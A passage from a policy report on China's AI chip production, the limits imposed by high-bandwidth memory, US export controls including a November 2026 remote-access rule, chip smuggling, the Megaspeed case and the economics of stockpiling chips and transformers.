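Memory limits China's output of AI chips more than logic does. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has just begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds perhaps a tenth as much. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best from South Korea.

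Huawei has filled the gap with foreign HBM bought before the controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it is making now. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million that year.

China could make many more AI chips by 2030. Epoch AI's optimistic case for that year assumes that China starts processing 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes today, but still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

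Packaging is one of China's stronger areas. Foreign chip companies have sent work to Chinese packaging firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's larger transistors by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. American export controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment this requires. Stacking is harder for large AI chips, because each stack needs two good dies and has to shed far more heat than a phone chip. Huawei is trying the method on phones first and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies in 2028.

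### Electricity, money and larger clusters

China has little trouble finding power for the chips it can get. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, according to TIME, and in 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, though most of this was wind and solar. At a cautious 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, all of Huawei's 2026 chips would need less than 2 gigawatts. One new site could eventually supply that much. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that Envision, a green technology company, opened a campus in Inner Mongolia in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts.

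The state also directs money and customers towards domestic chips. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a national venture fund worth about $138 billion that invests in fields such as AI and semiconductors, alongside provincial funds. Beijing creates demand for domestic chips by restricting imports. By November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were reportedly stored in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was holding back approval for large purchases. American companies raise far more private money, but Chinese chipmakers can expand with less fear of losing customers.

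Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical links. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the system runs at about 300 petaflops and uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Nvidia's specifications list about 180 petaflops for its 72-chip GB200 rack at the same 16-bit precision.

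| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 rack | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Petaflops | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Electricity | – | – | nearly 4 |

For the same amount of computing, the Huawei system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity (nearly 4 ÷ 1.7) and 3.2 times as many chips (5.3 ÷ 1.7). China can supply the extra electricity, but the extra chips are a much greater problem because China is short of chips.

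Huawei is also falling further behind Nvidia. Nvidia's B300 is already rated at nearly seven times as many low-precision operations per second as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to grow to 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei plans to compensate with a system of 8,192 chips, due at the end of 2026. A system that large can't connect every pair of chips at full speed, so its performance depends heavily on software that keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

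Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027. If that works, it will be the best evidence yet that large Huawei clusters can train leading models.

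### Compute rented abroad

Between a fifth and a quarter of the compute available to Chinese companies is in other countries. Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The underlying numbers are slightly lower. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the same study, gives 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million in 2026, and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027:

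1 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 22 per cent, and 2.8 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 32 per cent.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at roughly a fifth in November 2026. The newsletter had estimated more than a third in April, before it revised its model, so these numbers are uncertain. IFP's forecast for 2027 now looks too high, because American rules that took effect on 19 November restrict this kind of rental.

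Rented chips matter more than their share suggests, because they are newer and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can't legally buy for use in China.

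China couldn't rely on this overseas compute in a war. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Their operators could disconnect Chinese customers in a day, and would have good reason to if Washington threatened to stop supplying the data centres.

### What an emergency would change

The first gains would come from machines already in China, many of which are idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that only about 20 per cent of the country's installed compute is in use at any moment. ChinaTalk earlier estimated China's total supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8–4.8 million. If the total is 2.8 million and the state raised the share in use to 40 per cent, the added computing would equal that of 560,000 more H100-equivalents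 running all the time.

China has strong legal powers that it could use to expand its AI computing. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, once the legislature's standing committee decides to mobilise, the authorities can requisition civilian equipment and facilities, with compensation. They can also take control of industries such as energy and information networks. The Communist Party can often get what it wants from large companies without using the law.

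Using the machines together would be harder than seizing them. A national platform already monitors 1,129 computing facilities, but it can assign work to only 110,000 petaflops of computing capacity, about 7 per cent of China's official total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is probably in small clusters with different makes of chip, which are better for running models than for training them.

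The next step would be to switch production lines from phone processors to AI chips. Tom's Hardware, in *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, notes that the two compete for the same SMIC wafers. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. Without enough HBM, most of those dies would be useless in the usual designs.

The Ascend 950PR avoids this problem because it uses memory similar to a phone's. Each chip needs 128 gigabytes, as much as about 11 phones with 12 gigabytes each. If the government wanted 5 million more chips in a year, they would need as much memory as 55 million phones, about a fifth of those sold in China annually. They would also take 200,000 SMIC wafers, or 28 per cent of its advanced capacity. The chips would add 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times Huawei's total output in 2026.

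That is a rough upper estimate. Chinese phones also use Korean and American memory, which a war might cut off, and Huawei may need a special version of the memory that CXMT can't quickly make in such numbers. The first extra chips would appear after about eight months. They would be good at reading long documents and other work that involves a lot of calculation for each piece of data, but much slower at writing answers, which depends on fast memory.

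A government that ignored cost could accept very poor yields. Assuming a wafer costs $10,000 and produces 25 working chips, the silicon for each chip costs $400. Halving the yield would raise this to $800, only 4 per cent of the $20,000 that Epoch AI thinks a 950DT might sell for. SMIC has enough wafers to make up for the lost chips. Poor yields are more damaging in HBM, which has no spare supply. CXMT uses only about 9 per cent of its wafers for HBM, so it could convert more of its DRAM lines, but it would need more equipment for the vertical wiring, and export controls cover much of that equipment.

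### Whether export controls hold China back

Those who think controls hold China back for years can point to the memory shortage, the gap in chip performance and high prices in China. A B300 system that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million there in October. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that controls have made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies.

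The latest limits on renting have also had quick effects. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Z.ai is behind schedule on its next main model. Moonshot has warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rules set "everyone back in China". These companies want the rules relaxed, so they may be exaggerating the harm.

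Critics of export controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they would never have won otherwise. ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* called the controls counterproductive in 2024. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its planned Nvidia spending for 2027, at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion), to Chinese suppliers. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* calculates that Huawei's AI chip revenue rose almost 14-fold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025.

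That growth is weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than it looks, because many of the chips contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. China also can't quickly add chipmaking capacity by spending more. Mint's *China's AI race* reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, while Chinese plants can't keep up with demand. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres.

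It is also unclear how much of China's drive for self-sufficiency is due to the controls. IFP argues that Beijing would require companies to buy domestic chips whatever Washington did. The H200s stuck in Hong Kong support this, because the United States was willing to license them and China was reluctant to let them in.

The two views partly concern different controls. Limits on selling finished chips probably help Huawei by sending it customers. Limits on lithography machines and HBM make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers, and have had the larger effect so far. These limits on machines and memory would matter most if an emergency came in the next two or three years. By 2030 China could have many times more HBM, and the same limits would constrain it much less.

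## How do export controls respond to a build-up, and how well do they work?

American export controls can cut off a rival's legal supply of new AI chips within days, but they do much less for buyers at home. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s, each with the computing power of an H100, are reportedly held in Hong Kong. They equal 30–46 per cent of what Chinese designers will probably make in 2026, but only about ten days of Nvidia's output. Controls have also left gaps for smugglers and companies that rent out chips, and they can't take back chips customers already have.

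### What the rules cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. For an AI chip, this depends on its performance, the country it is going to and the company that will use it.

BIS measures performance mainly by total processing performance (TPP). An H100 carries out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

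The strictest controls cover data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. They also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have a TPP of 5.92 or more per square millimetre of logic die. This density test stops a designer from selling several small chips that together match a restricted large one. Both limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

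The formula leaves out memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP just under 2,400, where a lower tier of controls begins, but gave it faster memory than the H100's. It was therefore slow at training but well suited to running finished models.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to about 45 countries, whoever the buyer is. They also need one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips are going to a different country. If BIS puts a company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, suppliers need a licence to send it anything the export rules cover, including ordinary spare parts.

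Many AI chips never pass through the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a contract manufacturer may send the finished servers straight to Malaysia. American rules still apply, because under the foreign direct product rule BIS claims authority over many goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or machines. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to more foreign-made goods and tightened controls on HBM, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Korean companies have to follow these rules because their fabs depend on American machines and parts.

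Chip factories must also check their customers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, BIS presumes that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer or packaging firm can show otherwise. BIS introduced this rule in January 2025, after dies that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in Huawei's AI chips.

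### How fast each instrument can act

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act fastest by writing to a single company. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting its H20 chip to China now required a licence, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and supply orders it could no longer use. BIS can send such a letter without public notice, but it binds only the company that receives it.

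An interim final rule binds everyone and can take effect before the public has commented. The Bureau of Industry and Security used one, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), to control high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools. Most of the rule took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register (2024).

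Agreements with allies are much slower. The United States restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022, but Japan's matching controls began in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September.

| Instrument | Example | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a company | Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | immediate |
| Entity List | Megaspeed, November 2026 | immediate, with up to 30 days for goods in transit |
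| Interim final rule | Remote access to chips, November 2026 | 3 days |
| Matching controls by allies | Japanese and Dutch tool controls, 2023 | 9–11 months after the American rule |

These times leave out the preparation. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company, in 2024, about two years before blacklisting it. Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips abroad for four years after the first controls. The House passed a bill against this in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it had not become law when the administration issued a rule in November. To act within days of an emergency, a government would need to have draft rules and a list of suspect companies ready.

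### Changes since 2022

American policy has tightened and loosened several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts leading AI chips and chipmaking tools for China |
| October 2023 | BIS covers the slower versions Nvidia had designed for China, and Chinese-owned firms abroad |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets worldwide licensing and country quotas |
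| April 2025 | BIS blocks the H20 |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 per cent of its H20 sales in China in return for licences |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider licences for the H200 |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and adds five countries |

The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had an unintended effect. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it created an opening for chip sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department closed that opening with guidance issued over a weekend. Nobody has established how many chips these companies bought in the meantime, and the guidance let data centres keep using them.

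#### Reopening H200 sales

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case.

The Federal Register (2026) lists the conditions for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Exporters must certify that the sales won't divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Sales of each product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States, so they can get at most a third of the combined total.

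It is unclear how many H200s Chinese companies have received. In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief said Washington had approved small quantities but Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them. The 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong by November are the best indication of how many Nvidia has sent, because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Since January, Beijing has done more than Washington to keep H200s out of Chinese data centres, by holding back approval for large purchases.

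### The remote access rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which covers the use of chips over a network. Earlier rules applied only when a company shipped a chip, so a Malaysian data centre could legally buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing.

Suppliers now need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the limit is a combined TPP of 12 million. In H100s, that is

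12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA (2026) gives a rounded figure of 750. VOA gives a figure of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies a TPP of roughly 36,000 each, about the same as a B200 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

A cluster of 760 H100s needs about a megawatt of power. If it spends 40 per cent of its theoretical speed on useful 8-bit work, in 100 days it can do

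760 × 1,979 trillion × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about one eightieth of the largest training run known in mid-2025. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for research, small models and a modest number of users, but not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

#### Linked data centres and customer checks

The limit covers computing that customers use directly or through intermediaries. It also counts "linked data centers" together, including sites connected digitally, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one large cluster among several buildings. The IFP study cited earlier forecast that Chinese companies would use about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026. Replacing that computing legally would take more than 1,300 unconnected sites, each just under the limit. Those sites could run models but would be very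 awkward to use for training.

Before selling chips, suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who ultimately owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence. Suppliers can no longer usefully plead ignorance, and Nvidia and the server makers have to do much of the checking that BIS would struggle to do itself.

Companies now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies with data centres there are exempt if they report their shipments. An American cloud company in Singapore, for example, must still keep the computing it rents to Chinese customers within the limit.

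The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip isn't restricted when its designer is based in China, the five newly added countries or certain others. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's unused control on model weights.

#### The 90-day window and the exceptions

The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) said it applied immediately, but The Legal 500 and The Vanguard USA both reported that it took effect on publication. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

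A data centre that carries on without a licence faces "future export restrictions". BIS would find it hard to make a Malaysian company switch off chips it already owns, but it can stop the company from buying more, so the threat is stronger against operators that want to expand than against those that have all the chips they need. The Legal 500 says it is still unclear what happens to data centres that apply on time but don't get a licence within the 90 days.

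BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some large rentals. The United Arab Emirates keeps its favourable treatment, and BIS is expected to approve most sales there. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows, are exempt if the companies give BIS certain information. This lets Chinese shopping and social media apps keep running abroad. The same chips can train language models, so preventing misuse of the exemption depends on honest reports or good inspections.

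Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions or additions to the Entity List. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said the country's data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

#### China's response

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but China has so far not used its strongest options. China's account of the Trump–Xi meeting two days later didn't mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China then extended its pause on the mineral export ban until late January. Trump suggested that week that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

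The American and Chinese governments use export controls as bargaining chips, as they did in an earlier dispute. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and the following month China announced its broad rare earth controls. Each side then suspended its measure for a year under a trade deal, so controls can take effect within hours and be suspended a few weeks later. The American suspension was first set to run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A later notice extended it to 10 January 2027, the day China's pause also ends.

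### How much smuggling there is

A 2025 CNAS study estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on court cases, resellers' offers and press reports. If the 140,000 chips were each as powerful as an H100, they would equal about 5 per cent of China's total supply, which ChinaTalk estimated at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is too little to undo the controls, but enough for one company to train an advanced model if it could gather the chips in one place.

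Other evidence also suggests that smuggling is substantial. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each.

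Smuggled chips are also harder to use, because the buyer may not get repairs or support from Nvidia and may receive the chips in small batches. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips abroad in large, well-run clusters. Now that BIS has restricted renting, smuggling may well become more attractive.

#### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rents computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. It was a major buyer of Nvidia's chips and an official Nvidia cloud partner, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. The main accusation is that some of its chips went on to China.

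In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Commerce agents then inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police and interviewed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have been sent elsewhere, and Malaysia is also investigating.

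On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List and said it would normally refuse licences to supply them. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the reason as a "significant risk" that the companies are, or will become, involved in diversion. The listing is not a finding that they smuggled chips. Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers was legal before the November rule, so a criminal case would need evidence that Megaspeed moved restricted chips to China or lied about the chips' destination.

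Apex, one of the listed companies, belongs to Alibaba and obtains computing capacity for it in Southeast Asia, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing.

The case had large political effects. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to Alice Huang, but that the board reinstated him on 23 November. Reports that American officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence are unproven, and China rejects them.

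Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS had the power to list Megaspeed at any time, so the delay had more to do with politics and the search for evidence than with the law.

#### Location checks

CNAS wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and senators were still considering similar ideas in November.

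One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip takes at least

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow response proves less, because the network may be busy.

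Location checks could be a cheap way to verify where thousands of servers are without sending inspectors. An owner might still disconnect the chips or try to extract their secret keys, though a chip that stopped responding would at least give BIS a reason to investigate. The checks also don't show who is using a chip remotely, so they wouldn't help enforce the limit on Chinese customers.

The chip industry opposes making such checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the technology untested and potentially infeasible, and warns that rushing it could damage trust in American chips. The worry about trust is reasonable because foreign buyers may fear that a chip that reports its location could do other things too. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had already built optional location software, which weakens the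 claim that the technology may be infeasible.

### Whether sales to China take chips from Americans

CNAS argues that chip exports are zero-sum during a shortage, because every chip China buys is one that an American or allied company can't buy. This applies to older chips too, since they use some of the same packaging and memory capacity as new ones. CNAS cites a March 2026 analysis by Georgia Adamson and Tim Fist of IFP for this.

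Its best example is Nvidia's switch that month from the H200 to Vera Rubin, because OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered the newer chips. CNAS also doubts that any exporter can honestly certify, as the H200 rule requires, that sales to China don't divert capacity.

The size of the loss depends on which part is scarce. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM, and a B200 uses eight of the same generation. The memory in 600,000 H200s would therefore have been enough for

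600,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 450,000 B200s,

which together equal about 1 million H100s, or 4 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026. But each B200 also needs two logic dies, compared with one in an H200, so Nvidia would have needed 300,000 more dies and extra packaging. Rubin is harder to substitute, because it needs newer memory and 3 nanometre wafers, while the H200 uses the older 5 nanometre family. Nvidia's March decision is good evidence that the two chips compete for some capacity, but it doesn't mean that each cancelled H200 became a Rubin.

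CNAS is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the effect on American buyers is small. The stronger reason to block these sales is that the same 600,000 chips would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total supply.

#### The case for selling

Nvidia disputes the claim about American buyers, saying in December 2025 that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the United States gains when Chinese developers depend on American technology. In 2025 he called the controls a failure and said they had cut Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market from 95 per cent to 50 per cent.

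The argument about dependence has some support. Singh notes that most large Chinese technology companies still rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to train their models. If they rewrite their programs for Huawei's chips, they may not return to Nvidia's. Critics of worldwide controls also fear losing other markets. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule would cover many mainstream products and risk undermining American leadership.

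CNAS replies that Beijing is already spending billions on its own chips, and that buying American hardware doesn't keep a country dependent on it for long. It also expects Chinese companies to use the American chips they buy to compete with American firms in other countries.

The argument that chipmakers need revenue from China to fund research is weak while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell almost everything it makes to other buyers. It would be stronger in a glut, when Chinese sales could help pay for research that American companies weren't funding.

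Dependence gives Washington some influence in an emergency, but less than Nvidia suggests. A cut-off wouldn't disable chips that China already owns. Rented chips give Washington more influence, because operators can disconnect their customers. A real drawback of the November rule is that it pushes Chinese companies away from machines that Washington could have cut off in a crisis and towards ones it can't. But the rule also makes leading models harder for them to train in the meantime. Once they have trained a model, they can keep a copy at home even if they are later disconnected.

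### What controls could do in an emergency

In the first weeks, BIS could send letters to the main chip designers, suspend licences for China and stop new shipments to data centres with large Chinese customers. It could also pressure those data centres to disconnect these customers. Singh reports an IFP estimate that this could remove about a quarter of the AI compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2026. Other users could then use the chips in those data centres, though many of the chips would still be in Malaysia.

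A cut-off would add little to American supply. Even if US buyers got all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, that would be a one-time gain equal to only ten days of Nvidia's production. Taking those chips back could also be difficult, because they are on Chinese territory and Chinese companies may already own some of them.

To keep more chips at home, the government would have to restrict sales to friendly countries as well. In 2025 senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries, but Congress left it out of that year's defence law. In an emergency, the government could give domestic buyers similar priority by requiring licences for chip sales to every other country and withholding approvals until domestic orders were filled. Combined with priority orders under the Defense Production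 Act, this would let the government direct nearly all of Nvidia's output, including servers shipped straight from Taiwan to other countries.

Many of those chips might then sit in storage. CNAS says most American chip exports go to data centres that American companies are building abroad. If those companies had to bring the chips home, they would need powered buildings to house them, and a new gigawatt site takes about 16 months to build even with emergency powers. They would do better to keep using allied sites unless the emergency made those sites unsafe.

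Over several months, controls on parts and servicing would start to reduce China's own chip output. CNAS also proposes a list of approved HBM buyers. Only a handful of companies make chips that need raw HBM, so BIS could check each one and block sales to everyone else. This looks more practical than tracking millions of finished chips, and it targets the component Chinese chipmakers are most short of.

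Limits on chipmaking tools probably have the largest effect over several years, but they have to be in place long before the emergency. Announcing them in advance gives a rival time to buy machines, as Chinese companies did in 2023 before the Dutch rules took full effect.

### Harm to allies

Many of the countries that American controls affect most also supply the chip industry, including South Korea with HBM, the Netherlands with lithography machines and Japan with other tools and chemicals. If Washington cut them off from AI chips, it could lose their cooperation on the controls. The bill that would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers carries some of the same risk.

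South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory plants in China that need American equipment and parts. In 2025 BIS cancelled the standing permission that let suppliers serve these plants without individual licences, effective at the end of the year. BIS expected this to produce about 1,000 more licence applications a year, according to PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). The US government later gave the two companies annual approvals for 2026. During a memory shortage, a delay in those approvals could reduce the world's supply of ordinary memory and put more pressure on the Korean lines that make HBM.

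The November rule creates a similar problem in Southeast Asia. Singapore signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and mineral supply chains, in December 2025. Less than a year later, the United States put it on a list of likely routes for diversion. The exemption for American companies protects most of their projects, but local operators have to wait for licences that their American competitors don't need.

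CNAS sees Pax Silica as a way for allies to plan together. Without a shared plan, governments may all subsidise the same well-known bottlenecks and neglect less visible materials. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands might also impose controls in weeks, instead of the 9–11 months it took in 2023, if they agreed in peacetime on which exports they would stop in a crisis. They would have more reason to agree if Washington promised in return to keep supplying their data centres.

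## When does stockpiling help?

Stockpiling works best for things that are cheap to store and slow to replace, such as large power transformers. It works less well for finished AI chips, because better ones keep coming out and stored chips generate no revenue. A country that expects a blockade might still want to stockpile some.

### Four kinds of stock

The figures in this table are rough.

| Stock | How long it keeps | Loss of value | Cost | What it would replace |
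|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | years | about a third a year on the long-run trend | about $40,000 for an Nvidia B300 | five or six months of production |
| Logic dies and HBM | years, if dry and sealed | as fast as the chips they go into | hundreds of dollars each for older types | the months before packaging |
| Gases, chemicals and spare tool parts | weeks to many years | mostly slow | small next to a fab's output | deliveries to fabs that still work |
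| Large transformers | decades | very slow | several million dollars each | a wait of two years or more |

Stored dies and memory could become finished chips in about eight weeks if packaging lines were available, but most of those lines would be inaccessible in a war over Taiwan. The stockpile also has to contain matching parts, since memory certified for one chip may not work with another.

Production inputs vary widely in how long they can be stored. Liquid helium starts to boil away after about six weeks in a shipping container, while helium gas can stay underground for decades. The light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography keep for months. Pumps and seals can last for years on a shelf, but each fits only certain machines. None of these stocks would keep a fab running without electricity.

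Transformers are the best value for a stockpile. Suppose a gigawatt site needs ten at $5 million each, an invented but plausible figure. The site's computing hardware loses about $500 million in value for every month it sits idle, so the $50 million reserve would pay for itself if it let the site open three days sooner. In a 2012 American test, engineers moved a set of spare transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running in under a week. But utilities order transformers for particular voltages and sites, so a reserve would need a few adaptable designs. The site would also still need a source of electricity.

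### The cost of keeping 100,000 chips idle

Suppose a government buys 100,000 B300s, which are among Nvidia's main current AI chips, and leaves them in a warehouse for two years. They would cost about $4 billion, using Epoch AI's figure of roughly $40,000 each, and would equal only about six days of Nvidia's production in 2026.

The chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year, with a likely range of 36 to 66 per cent. At the central rate, buying the same performance two years later would cost

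$4 billion ÷ 1.49² ≈ $1.8 billion.

The government would have lost $2.2 billion, or between $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion over the likely range. Interest at an assumed 5 per cent adds $0.4 billion, for a total of about $2.6 billion before the cost of the warehouse.

Alternatively, a company could run the chips commercially under a contract that lets the government recall them, an arrangement similar to the commercial backup that Carroll proposes. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), in an update from October 2026, gives a rental price of $6.71 an hour for a B300. If customers rented the chips 80 per cent of the time, two years' income would be

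100,000 × 17,520 hours × 0.8 × $6.71 ≈ $9.4 billion.

The company would also have to pay for servers, a building and power. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, the site would need 200 megawatts for its hardware. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost $8.8 billion, including $6 billion for computing hardware. The table assumes that the rest of the site lasts 15 years. Its figure for electricity, staff and repairs is a guess.

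| Two-year cost, $ billion | Idle in a warehouse | Rented out, with recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware's loss of value | 2.2 | 3.3 |
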